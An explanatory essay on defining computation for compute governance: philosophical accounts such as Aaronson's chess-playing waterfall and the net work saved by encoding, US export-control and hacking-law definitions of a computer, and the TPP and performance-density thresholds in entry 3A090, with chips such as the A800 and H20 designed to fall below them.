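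A limit in FLOP/s applies to usable computing speed, so idle and locked chips may count towards it. They add nothing to a training total in FLOP, which measures only the work done.

### Approximate readings

If users must be able to read outputs without error, a slide rule doesn't compute, and neither do the analog computers that engineers have used to solve differential equations. Copeland and Shagrir count analog computers as physical computers, and their modest thesis covers functions of continuous quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia, which words the requirement this strictly, also says that successful analog computation needs only approximate measurement. Its wording is probably strict because the constraints came from the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns functions of things like whole numbers and strings of letters. In Franchette's looser version, users need to prepare inputs and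 measure outputs only to the degree of approximation they want.

Digital hardware also makes errors, as when a memory chip turns a 0 into a 1. These errors are rare because designers leave a gap between the voltages that mean 0 and those that mean 1, and a little noise seldom turns one into the other. A slide rule has no such gaps, so two people may read the same setting as 2.34 and 2.35.

In comments under *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation*, Piccinini says that two observations count as different only if the observer can tell them apart. We could therefore treat analog and digital devices alike by counting only the readings that a user can reliably distinguish. A user who can read a slide rule to three digits can distinguish 900 values from 1.00 to 9.99. Many AI chips multiply 8-bit numbers, which have at most 256 different values. Anyone writing a rule that excluded analog devices for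 being imprecise would have to explain why it still covered those chips.

Maley raised another difficulty in the same comments, which is that a circuit can use a continuous voltage to control another part of the system without anyone observing the exact value. This doesn't make the circuit unusable, because the constraint on reading applies only to the inputs and outputs of the whole system. The Encyclopedia treats neural networks this way, noting that the most relevant ones have digital inputs and outputs but typically work by non-digital processes inside. A chip that multiplied with continuous voltages would pass even the strict version if its inputs and outputs were digits.

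### Schmitz's objection

Schmitz objects that the constructibility constraint relies on an assumption that Piccinini never states. The argument runs as follows:

1. To find out which computations people can use, we need to know which computing devices they can build.
2. To find out which devices they can build, we need to know which operations they can reliably carry out on physical objects while building.
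3. But those operations are what we were trying to discover, because a computer works by carrying out reliable operations on physical objects.

The laws of physics don't resolve this circularity, because people can physically do many things that nobody would include in a model of computing. For example, an operation in a quantum computer may rotate a qubit's state by some angle. In any real machine, the exact angle will almost certainly be uncomputable, yet theorists don't count these exact operations as part of quantum computing.

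Schmitz thinks the other constraints don't help much because they also depend on what people can build. Whether a user can repeat a process or set its input depends on the equipment available to her. Even an unreadable output might become readable if someone built a device to convert it.

Schmitz thinks Piccinini escapes the circle by assuming that people build computers through steps a Turing machine could compute. He considers this a good default, but points out that it may be wrong in a world that isn't classical. The assumption could also make the modest thesis look more likely than it is, because if builders are limited to Turing-computable steps, it is less surprising that their machines have similar limits.

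This seems a strong objection to using constructibility as evidence for the modest thesis, but a much weaker one to using the constraints as a test for existing hardware. Factories produce graphics processors in large numbers, so we don't need a theory of building to know that people can build them, and customers can show that they can set the inputs and read the outputs. The objection matters more for rules that must cover hardware that doesn't exist yet. If drafters defined a usable device by today's methods of building and operating chips, the definition would miss any machine that people later learned to build or operate in another way.

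## The cost of encoding and decoding

A device can meet all six usability constraints even if its user does the whole calculation herself while decoding. Computer scientists exclude such cases by limiting how much work encoding and decoding may take.

### The waterfall that plays chess

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses a version of the triviality argument in which a waterfall plays chess. Each starting state of the waterfall leads to one final state, and if the laws of physics are reversible, no two starting states lead to the same one. We can therefore label any finite list of starting states, along with their final states, so that the waterfall follows whatever one-to-one rule we like, such as one that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1, 3 into 4 and 4 into 2.

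| Starting state | Label | Final state | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | t₁ | 3 |
| s₂ | 2 | t₂ | 1 |
| s₃ | 3 | t₃ | 4 |
| s₄ | 4 | t₄ | 2 |

With a longer list, we could label each starting state of the waterfall with a chess position, and its final state with the same position plus a good move. The waterfall would then "play" chess from every position on the list.

Aaronson asks how someone would use the waterfall to choose a move. They would need a reduction, an efficient method for solving one problem using a solution to another. For example, someone with a table of squares can use it to multiply, because a × b is a quarter of (a + b)² − (a − b)². To find 7 × 5, they look up 12² = 144 and 2² = 4, subtract to get 140, and divide by 4 to get 35. The table saves work because adding, subtracting and dividing by four are much easier than multiplying two long numbers.

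The waterfall does not reduce the work in this way. The labels on its final states follow no pattern except that each contains a good move, so the only apparent way to find the right label is to work out a good move first.

Aaronson turns this into a test that compares chess programs that can consult the waterfall, even repeatedly, with programs that can't. He conjectures that for every program that consults the waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without it, using similar time and memory. If so, consulting the waterfall saves nothing, and the encoding and decoding do all the computation needed to play chess. He adds that the waterfall's irrelevance to chess would then be a fact that doesn't depend on any observer, which is what Searle denied.

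Nobody has proved the conjecture. Aaronson concedes that certainty would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls and of how we write their states as strings of digits, but he thinks the conjecture is overwhelmingly likely. He argues more fully for the general principle that calling two computations equivalent is empty unless we can translate between them by a method too weak to solve either problem alone.

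The principle comes from attempts by computer scientists to define the hardest problems that have efficient solutions. They call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem counts as hardest if a program could use its solution to solve any other problem in this group. The definition must limit what the program can do without that help, because a program allowed polynomial time could solve the other problem directly, and every problem would then count as hardest. A common limit is to give the program very little working memory, which experts believe, but haven't proved, is too little to solve all of these problems without help.

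The chess test has the same loophole if "similar time" allows any polynomial slowdown. A program could then simulate a fast chess-playing laptop rather than use it, so the laptop would fail the test along with the waterfall. To distinguish them, we have to compare actual amounts of work.

### Why the board has to grow

Theorists measure how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, but a standard chessboard has a fixed size. Aaronson discusses this in connection with a different question, why someone who knows the rules of chess doesn't thereby know how to play perfectly. He suggests that perfect play on the standard board might take about 10⁶⁰ steps. No real machine could carry out that many, but because the number is fixed, theorists who measure only growth would class the computation as efficient. A polynomial limit on an encoder would therefore allow it to do the whole computation.

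On an n × n board, by contrast, theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method plays perfectly for every n. An encoder and decoder that run in polynomial time therefore can't be playing perfect chess on their own. Aaronson accepts that results about how running time grows can be irrelevant at the sizes people care about, but says this seldom happens in practice.

Results about growth also require a measure of input size that the encoding doesn't distort. A number with 20 binary digits can take about a million tally marks to write, so a method that takes one step per mark seems fast relative to the number of marks but very slow relative to the number of digits. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026) describes a software library that guards against this distortion by requiring every encoding to come with limits on how much it expands or compresses the data.

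### Hiding the work

Encodings can hide work in ordinary arithmetic too. Finding the prime factors of 1591 takes some effort, but it takes none if the number is already written as 37 × 43. Aaronson uses factoring to show that every computational problem comes with assumptions about the encoding of its inputs and outputs.

Wolpert and Korbel discuss the extreme case where the encoded starting state is already the answer and the device only has to leave it unchanged. They suggest limiting the time or memory that a Turing machine would need for the encoding and decoding, for instance to polynomial time. Such a limit also makes practical sense, since a user with a slow encoder couldn't set up the device in time. They admit that the limit may be too strict when the computation itself needs more than polynomial time, and suggest a looser version for those cases.

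Cotler and Rezchikov (2024), in *Computational Dynamical Systems*, construct a machine that only counts, yet "simulates" a universal computer. The machine keeps the computer's starting configuration on its tape and adds a single 1 at each step. After seven steps, the decoder reads the starting configuration, counts seven 1s, and works out what configuration the universal computer would reach in seven steps. This shows only that either the machine or its decoder is at least as powerful as a universal computer, and here it is the decoder.

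Cotler and Rezchikov exclude the counter by limiting the decoder's running time based on the length of its result. The counter's decoder exceeds any such limit because its work grows with the number of 1s even when the result stays the same length. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) applies similar limits to cellular automata, where an encoder could hide computing in a pattern spread over an infinite grid.

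With these definitions, Cotler and Rezchikov can prove that some systems don't compute universally, where Aaronson could only conjecture. They show that two broad classes of smooth systems, one including very regular motion and the other a standard kind of chaos, can't simulate a universal computer if the simulation has to tolerate small errors in the starting state. They don't establish whether a real waterfall belongs to either class.

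### The dispute over counterfactuals

Readers of Aaronson disagree about whether his test goes beyond the counterfactual condition. Some say it doesn't, because a program that consults the waterfall needs good answers for whatever position comes up, so the test depends on what the waterfall would have done from other starting states. On this view, the test doesn't refute the claim that a waterfall once went through the steps of a particular game. Others reply that a single game is no evidence that a system can play chess, since a short list of moves would reproduce it. They say Aaronson's argument is about how complex a system must be to play at all.

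The critics are right that the test needs more than one position. Bishop holds that every open system goes through the trace of an automaton's run, and someone can accept Aaronson's test without giving up that view. But the test excludes systems that the counterfactual condition allows. Cotler and Rezchikov's counter would have given a correct result from any starting configuration. The labelled waterfall covers every position on its list, provided its surroundings don't interfere. Both fail the test only because encoding their inputs and decoding their outputs takes too much work.

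### Short mappings

*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) limits the length of the mapping instead of the time it takes to use. On this account, an interpretation of a physical system consists of a mapping and an encoding, and it must meet a counterfactual condition. Among the interpretations that meet this condition, Millhouse favors the simplest, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result.

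The bedside lamp's mapping is very short: lit means Odd, dark means Even, and a 1 means a press of the button. The waterfall's mapping would need either a huge table of labels or a program that works out the labels and includes a way to play chess.

In *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), Millhouse treats implementation as a matter of degree. He judges the length of a mapping relative to the complexity of the abstract machine, so a complicated computer may have a longer mapping than a lamp. Changing the programming language alters the lengths by at most a fixed amount. He also argues that virtual memory, which critics had used against mapping accounts, adds less complexity than they supposed.

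A short mapping can still be slow to use. Suppose a chess machine printed a number hundreds of digits long whose smaller prime factor stood for its move. A program that tried every divisor would be a few lines long, but nobody could wait for it to finish. A mapping can also be long but fast, like a codebook with thousands of arbitrary entries that a user can look up instantly. Aaronson's test is closer to what a buyer of hardware cares about, because it counts the time and memory needed to use the device.

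Inspectors would also struggle to apply Millhouse's criterion, since no general procedure can find the shortest program for every string. Pseudorandom generators, which turn a short random seed into a long string in which no efficient method can detect a pattern, could make this harder in practice. Aaronson notes that nobody has proved such generators exist, although modern cryptography relies on the belief that they do. If they exist, a device's behaviour could have a short description and still look random to inspectors.

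Encryption can make a useful device look like the waterfall. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, lets a machine calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The output is unreadable to whoever runs the machine, but the holder of the key can read the correct answer. Aaronson mentions homomorphic encryption as a subject for philosophers to explore but doesn't apply it to the waterfall. Still, it suggests that an observer's failure to find a pattern is poor evidence that a device isn't computing.

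### Net work saved

Aaronson's comparison suggests a practical measure of what a device contributes, the work it saves its user after subtracting the work of encoding and decoding. He doesn't propose it as a test for hardware, and neither do Wolpert and Korbel or Cotler and Rezchikov, so the application to hardware here is an extension of their ideas. In symbols,

net work saved = W − (E + D),

where W is the least work that would give the user the same answer without the device, E is the work of encoding and D is the work of decoding.

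Multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, makes up most of the work of training a typical AI model. To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a user puts in two grids of about 17 million numbers each and gets one back, so about 50 million numbers move in or out. Computing each number in the result requires multiplying 4,096 pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running total, so the full calculation takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion.

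| Size of each matrix | Numbers moved in and out | Operations | Operations per number moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 16 | 1.3 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 524,288 | 43 |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | about 50 million | about 137 billion | about 2,700 |

Even if it took ten operations to encode or decode each number, E + D would be about 500 million operations, less than half a percent of the total. With 2 × 2 matrices, encoding and decoding at the same rate would take more work than it saved. For the waterfall, the encoder or decoder has to work out the chess moves, so E + D is at least as large as W and the user saves no work.

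The measure also handles the device that outputs only zeros. Under Putnam's weaker result, that device carried out an elaborate primality test. But W is zero however many internal steps someone attributes to the device, because its user already knows the output will be zero.

Net work differs from a FLOP count because W depends on the best method available to the user. Some methods multiply large matrices in fewer operations than the standard one. A user who had such a method would save fewer than 137 billion operations by using a chip that ran the standard one. A billion wasted operations would raise the chip's FLOP count without saving the user any more work. Nobody knows the least possible W for most problems, so in practice W has to be based on the best known method.

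### A lookup table, a storage drive and encrypted data

A lookup table stores answers in advance. A table of all the products of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 entries, and each lookup saves one multiplication, minus the effort of the lookup. If we count the work of filling in the table as encoding, the table saves nothing until people have used it more than 65,536 times. Tables also grow quickly with the length of the numbers. One for 16-bit numbers needs about 4.3 billion entries, and one for 32-bit numbers about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a chip that multiplies long numbers has to calculate the products.

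An ordinary storage drive returns the data its user stored. Getting that output from the input takes no calculation, so the drive saves the user no computing, however useful it is. The same is true of the rock on the hot stove, which counted as a one-bit memory under the usability constraints.

A drive that arrives with a trained AI model on it is a harder case. The model might have taken 10²⁵ operations to train, and copying it saves the buyer all of them. If we counted W in full, the drive would look more powerful than most data centres. We can avoid this by including in E the work of producing the stored answers, whoever did it. The training is then attributed to the cluster that carried it out, not to the drive. If the drive were copied thousands of times, we would still have to decide how to divide the original work among the copies.

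In the last case, the chip receives encrypted data. Suppose it holds the key, decrypts the two large matrices, multiplies them and encrypts the result. If encrypting and decrypting take the user 100 operations per number, she does about 5 billion operations and still saves over 130 billion. With homomorphic encryption, the chip never decrypts anything and does far more operations than the plain multiplication would need, but the extra operations don't save her any more work.

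The same chip saves no work for anyone without the key, because they can't read its output. An inspector therefore couldn't measure the net work by watching the chip run. She could instead give an identical chip two unencrypted matrices of her own and check the product. This would show what the hardware can do for a competent user, whatever its owner is using it for.

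## How statutes and export lists define a computer

Legislators and export officials have been defining computers for decades without deciding which philosophical account is right. An exporter needs to know whether a machine requires a licence before shipping it, and a court hearing a hacking case needs to know whether the device involved was a computer.

### The digital computer in US export law

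The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls on commercial goods, publishes a glossary as part 772 of its regulations. In it, a digital computer is equipment that can do all of the following "in the form of one or more discrete variables":

1. accept data
2. store data or instructions, in storage that may be fixed or rewritable
3. process data by following a stored sequence of instructions that can change
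4. output data.

The regulations don't give examples of what each condition excludes, but some follow from the wording.

| Condition | Something that fails it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete variables | a slide rule | its lengths vary continuously |
| Accepts data | a detector beside a radioactive sample | it writes digits but takes no input |
| Stores data or instructions | an AND gate on its own | its output depends only on the present voltages |
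| Follows changeable stored instructions | the bedside lamp | it stores one bit, but no instructions |
| Outputs data | arguably, a controller that only fires an airbag | it produces an action |

The condition about instructions excludes the most machines. Under an accompanying note, replacing a fixed storage device counts as modifying the instructions, but physically changing the wiring doesn't. ENIAC, an electronic machine built for the US Army in the 1940s, would therefore have failed this condition at first, because its operators programmed it by plugging in cables and setting switches. A cheap pocket calculator probably fails too if its instructions are a permanent part of the chip that does the arithmetic.

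None of the philosophical accounts requires a computer to store instructions. That requirement is closer to Turing's idea of a universal machine, but even a controller that could execute only three kinds of instruction, and so isn't universal, could meet it.

In other respects the definition resembles the stricter accounts. The word "can" means that equipment counts even when it is switched off. The glossary also defines "equipment" as a combination of parts and software that work together to perform a function. That definition excludes the rock for much the same reason as Piccinini's mechanistic account. The requirements to accept and output data roughly match two of his usability constraints, settable inputs and readable outputs. The glossary doesn't define "data", so it leaves open whether a machine's states have to represent anything.

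The definition still covers a huge number of machines. Many washing machines and most storage drives contain a small processor whose program the manufacturer can replace, although a drive does no computing for its user. This breadth does little harm, because the control list adds further conditions. Entry 4A003 covers a digital computer only if it exceeds a speed limit. It also has a rule for computers inside other equipment. For example, if a hospital scanner can't work without its computer, and the computer accounts for no more than 35% of the scanner's value, officials classify the computer according to the scanner.

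The definition has changed little since 2001, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, used almost exactly the same words. Speed limits go out of date much faster. The Bureau (2023) expected that companies would soon be able to build computers above the limits then in force without any additional technology. Some older export controls included numbers in the description of the computer itself. One covered certain digital computers with more than 2,048 bits of internal memory, far less than an internet-connected light bulb has today.

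### Hybrid, analog and locked machines

The glossary's definition of a hybrid computer, also still in force, is much looser. It covers any equipment that can accept data, process it in both analog and digital form, and output it. The equipment doesn't need to store anything or follow a program. A digital bathroom scale might qualify, since it turns a continuously varying voltage into digits and displays them. The control list again narrows the definition, as entry 4A102 covers only hybrid computers specially designed for modelling, simulating or designing certain rockets and missiles.

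The neighbouring entry, 4A101, covers machines, including analog computers, built to withstand the conditions aboard rockets and missiles. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definition of Terms* (2012) does not define "analog computer", so exporters had to rely on the term's ordinary meaning.

The word "can" also raises the problem of locked chips. Export law already addresses a similar problem with encryption equipment. The current glossary defines "cryptographic activation" as a technique by which a manufacturer switches on an item's encryption for a particular unit or customer, for instance with a licence key. The main entry for encryption equipment excludes encryption that only a secure mechanism of this kind can switch on, but the list controls the means of activation separately. A rule for AI chips could likewise exclude locked computing speed and separately control the means of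 unlocking it, if the lock were hard enough to defeat.

### A list of kinds

Entry 4A004 doesn't mention speed. It covers three kinds of computer, and the technical notes to the entry describe them as follows:

- A systolic array computer lets its user control the flow and modification of data "at the logic gate level" while it runs.
- A neural computer imitates one or more neurons. Its hardware can adjust the strength and number of the connections between its components in response to earlier data.
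- An optical computer uses light to represent data, and its logic elements are optical devices coupled directly to one another.

The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's control list names systolic array, neural and optical computers. The entry has no speed limit, so it covers a slow optical computer but not a very fast conventional one, which has to fall under another entry. The 2012 glossary listed all three terms, but the current one leaves neural and optical computers to the notes.

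The names fit modern AI hardware badly. Engineers use "systolic array" for a grid of simple processing units that pass data to their neighbours in step, and Google's Tensor Processing Units multiply matrices this way. Elsewhere, the bureau's glossary uses the term in the same sense, listing systolic arrays among structured arrays of processing elements. But Google's customers can't control the data at the level of individual gates, so on a plain reading these chips fall outside the entry.

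Graphics processors that train neural networks also seem to fall outside the definition of a neural computer. They store the strengths of the network's connections as numbers in memory, and training changes those numbers but not the circuits. An official could count memory as hardware and treat changing the numbers as adjusting the connections, but then any laptop would become a neural computer as soon as someone trained a small network on it. Under either reading, the definition fails to single out the machines that matter for AI.

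The notes also describe optical computers as a type of computer and neural computers as "computational devices", but the glossary has no entry for "computer" or "computational". This rarely matters in practice, because sellers of optical computers usually call them optical computers.

### Hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, defines a computer as any electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical or other "high speed data processing device performing logical, arithmetic, or storage functions" (18 U.S.C. § 1030). The definition also includes data storage and communications facilities that are directly related to such a device or operate with it. It is very broad because it joins the three functions with "or", so a data processing device that performs only storage functions qualifies. "High speed" narrows it very little, since the statute sets no minimum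 speed and almost any electronic circuit is fast by human standards.

Congress excluded automated typewriters and typesetters, portable hand-held calculators, and "other similar" devices from the definition of a computer in the federal hacking law. Congress could accept that a calculator computes and still decide that the law should not cover it.

In *United States v. Kramer* (2011), a federal appeals court considered whether a basic mobile phone was a computer. Neil Kramer had pleaded guilty to taking a minor across state lines for criminal sexual activity, and had used a Motorola phone to contact the victim. The sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence when an offender uses a computer to commit this kind of crime, and they use the hacking statute's definition of a computer. Kramer argued that a phone he had used only for calls and text messages wasn't a computer.

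The court disagreed. The prosecution had submitted the phone's manual and specifications, which showed that it had a processor, stored data and ran software. The court found nothing in the definition that excluded devices without an internet connection, and thought an exception for typewriters and calculators would be an odd way to exclude such devices. It accepted that Congress might not have expected the definition to cover mobile phones, but said that narrowing it should be left to Congress or the Sentencing Commission. The trial judge had sentenced Kramer to 168 months in prison, and said the sentence would have been 140 months if the phone had not counted as a computer.

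The court also quoted the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who had pointed out that the definition could cover coffee makers, microwave ovens, watches and children's toys. The wording had stayed the same while manufacturers put processors into more and more household goods.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 doesn't define "computer", leaving its meaning to the courts. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data in any computer, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The Act does explain what counts as access and when it is unauthorised. In 1989 the Law Commission, which reviews English law, had advised against defining "computer", partly because the definitions it had seen were so complicated that they would have caused more arguments.

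In a 1997 British case about a breath-testing machine with an inaccurate clock, Lord Hoffmann called a computer a device for storing, processing and retrieving information. The case concerned a different statute, on evidence from computers, so his description doesn't settle what the word means in the 1990 Act.

### Three drafting methods

Drafters who define a computer by function describe what the equipment can do, as the US glossary does for digital computers. This kind of definition also applies to machines invented after the rule was written, and an exporter can check a machine against the conditions before shipping it. However, it typically covers too much as the function becomes common, as happened with the hacking statute. Manufacturers can also design around a condition. For example, a chip with its program permanently wired in would fall outside the definition of a digital computer,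 even if it did its one task faster than any programmable machine.

A list of kinds of computer, such as entry 4A004, is narrower and often easier to apply. A customs officer with a product's documentation may be able to recognise an optical computer without measuring anything. But the drafters have to guess which kinds will matter, and if they guess wrong, the list can stay in force for years without covering the important machines. Its terms may also stop matching engineers' usage, as "systolic array" has.

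Leaving the term to courts avoids both problems, at least at first. Judges can follow ordinary usage as it changes, and there is no definition to exploit. They would compare new devices with clear cases, which is roughly how Shagrir tests accounts of computation. But the answer comes late. A prosecutor can wait for a judge to decide whether a strange device is a computer, but a company needs to know before it ships one.

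Existing rules mix these methods. The hacking statute describes a function and then lists exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012) names several kinds of machine that entry 4A003 includes, such as array processors and digital signal processors, so that exporters don't have to argue about whether each is a digital computer. Entry 4A001 covers "electronic computers" that work in extreme temperatures or withstand radiation, and relies on the ordinary meaning of that phrase.

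### Conduct and possession

A broad definition of a computer does little harm in hacking law because owning a computer isn't an offence. A person commits an offence only by gaining access without authority or doing something else the statute forbids. If a coffee maker counts as a computer, its owner has no new duties, and the law protects it from intruders. The broad definition did add 28 months to Kramer's sentence, but he had already committed a crime.

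If a compute rule instead borrowed the same definition and required everyone who possessed a computer to register it, anyone with a microwave oven would have to register it. In a country with 30 million households, each with ten such devices, the register would need 300 million entries, and officials would have to find the few large clusters among them. Leaving courts to define the term would be no better, since owners would have to guess whether they were breaking the law.

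Hacking laws also give manufacturers little reason to design computers that fall outside the legal definition. But if a compute rule attaches burdensome duties to possessing a computer, manufacturers and buyers have good reason to look for hardware that falls just outside it. The definition in a compute rule must therefore meet a much higher standard than the one in a hacking law. It must be narrow enough to spare ordinary owners and also hard to design around.

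Export controls raise a similar problem because shipping a machine can require a licence even if the exporter has done nothing wrong. Officials have mainly responded by adding limits on speed, design and purpose to a broad idea of a computer. For AI chips, the US limits apply to integrated circuits and use measures such as Total Processing Performance (TPP), so an exporter can apply them without deciding whether a chip is a digital computer.

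## Measuring which chips a rule covers

Entry 3A090, the main US control on AI chips, covers integrated circuits that have at least one digital processing unit and exceed certain performance limits. The chip in a washing machine has such a unit but falls below the limits. An exporter therefore has to find out how fast a chip performs one particular operation and, in some cases, whether it was designed or marketed for data centres.

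### Total Processing Performance

The operation is the multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A chip repeats this step billions of times when it multiplies large matrices. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula for Total Processing Performance (TPP):

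TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, and bit length is the length of the numbers it multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations.

NVIDIA rates its H100 SXM, a widely used data-centre accelerator, at about 990 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The chip's circuits perform about 270,000 multiply-accumulates on each tick of a clock that ticks about 1.83 billion times a second, which gives the 495 trillion per second.

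| H100 number format | Trillion operations per second (2 × MacTOPS) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| 16-bit | 990 | 16 | 15,840 |
| 8-bit | 1,980 | 8 | 15,840 |

The H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, roughly because the circuits and wires for one 16-bit number have room for two 8-bit numbers. Doubling the speed while halving the bit length leaves their product unchanged, so a manufacturer can't lower the TPP by quoting the 8-bit speed. If two formats give different scores, as 64-bit and 16-bit do here, the exporter uses the higher score.

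Weighting by bit length is a convention and doesn't measure the work exactly. Multiplying 23 by 47 by hand takes four single-digit products. Similarly, a 16-bit multiplication breaks down into four 8-bit ones, but TPP counts it as only two. A designer who dropped support for long numbers might therefore fit more multipliers onto the same silicon and get a higher TPP.

NVIDIA also advertises a 16-bit speed twice the one above, but that figure assumes that half the numbers in one of the matrices are zeros the chip can skip. TPP uses the speed for ordinary matrices.

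### The limits of 2022

The first version of the entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both. The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by bit length, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be capable of exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-exchange threshold made sense because developers train large models on many chips that constantly have to share results. A companion entry with lighter restrictions, 3A991.p, started at 8 trillion operations per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

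NVIDIA's A100 reached both limits, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, NVIDIA announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same computing speed as the A100 but links of only 400 gigabytes per second, and NVIDIA said nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The company later made a similar version of the H100, the H800.

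The bureau had also not defined "operation". Someone who counted a multiply-accumulate as one operation would have scored the A100 at 2,496 and concluded that it needed no licence under this entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) acknowledged the ambiguity after companies complained. One company asked whether the term covered any kind of data processing, including that done by a network router, and the bureau replied that it had not meant to cover telecommunications equipment. In October 2023 the bureau replaced the undefined term with the multiply-accumulate and introduced TPP.

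### Performance density

The bureau dropped the limit on links in the same rule, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It had learned that some chips outside the entry could train AI models almost as well as the chips inside it. (In its reply to one comment, the bureau says that it kept the limit, but the new text of the entry doesn't contain one.)

A limit on TPP alone would have left an obvious way around the rule. Four chips with a TPP of 4,700 each have a combined TPP of 18,800, more than the H100's 15,840, but none of them reaches 4,800. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the applicable area, in square millimetres, of the chip's die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits). The applicable area includes only logic dies made with modern non-planar transistors, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon made with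 older ones. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is 15,840 ÷ 814, or about 19.5.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Paragraph a covers the most powerful chips. Paragraph b covers weaker chips that a developer with enough money could still use to train large models. The bureau made these weaker chips easier to export.

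A manufacturer can still avoid the entry by spreading the computing over more silicon, but this gets expensive. A chip with a TPP of 4,799 would need about 3,000 mm² to get its density below 1.6, and a standard chip-printing machine can expose only about 858 mm² at once. Chips with a very low TPP fall outside the entry at any density. Eleven chips with a TPP of 1,500 add up to slightly more than one H100, although their owner would have to connect them and divide the work among them.

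NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, falls just below the new limits. Its widely reported speed is 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. NVIDIA reportedly built it on the H100's large die with much of the computing capacity disabled, so its density is about 2.9. Its TPP is slightly too low for paragraph b.1 to cover it, and its density is too low for b.2.

| Chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Covered in 2022? | Covered from late 2023? |
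|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 19.5 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 19.5 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | no | no |

### Chips designed or marketed for data centres

The notes to the entry list the types of chip it includes, among them graphics, tensor, neural, vision and text processors, programmable logic devices and custom chips for a single application. A chip's type has little effect on whether this entry covers it, unlike in entry 4A004, which lists neural and optical computers. A graphics processor below the limits is outside this entry whatever its maker calls it.

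A chip's purpose does matter under one note, which excludes from the entry any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Suppose two chips have a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 6. If a company sells one for gaming computers and the other for servers, only the server chip needs a licence under this entry. The bureau added the exclusion in 2023 so that the limits wouldn't cover more and more consumer chips as they got faster.

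A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is also covered, but its exporter may be able to use a licence exception after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security. The notification must include the TPP, the performance density, and a datasheet or other document showing what the chip was designed for and how the company markets it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card had a TPP of roughly 5,300, and the company released a slower version for China.

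One problem for the mechanistic account of computation was whether a thing's function comes from its designers or its users. The bureau considers designers and sellers and ignores users. Officials can check this fairly easily, since advertisements, unlike intentions, are public. Because the criterion covers chips that are either designed or marketed for data centres, a company can't exempt a server chip just by advertising it to gamers. But a buyer can still fill a data centre with gaming cards. The ceiling of 4,800 limits how much each card can contribute, which is probably a better safeguard than the advertising test.

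### Memory and links

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, assuming the numbers it needs are already in place. When a language model generates text for a single user, the chip must read all the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from memory for each token (a word or part of a word). For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the chip must read 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations per token.

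| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 3,350 |
| Time to read the weights | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms |
| Time to calculate at peak 8-bit speed | 0.5 ms | 0.07 ms |
| Tokens per second, limited by reading | about 57 | about 48 |

The H20 answers a single user's questions faster than the H100, even though its total processing performance (TPP) is less than a sixth of the H100's. With hundreds of simultaneous users, the H100 can use each weight many times after reading it once, which makes it several times faster than the H20. Training also reuses numbers many times, so TPP is a much better guide to training speed than to the speed of answering one user.

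The US government has gradually added memory to its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package next to an accelerator's processor. In April 2025 NVIDIA told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speeds. Officials had chosen two measures on which the H20 was strong and which the entry's limits did not cover.

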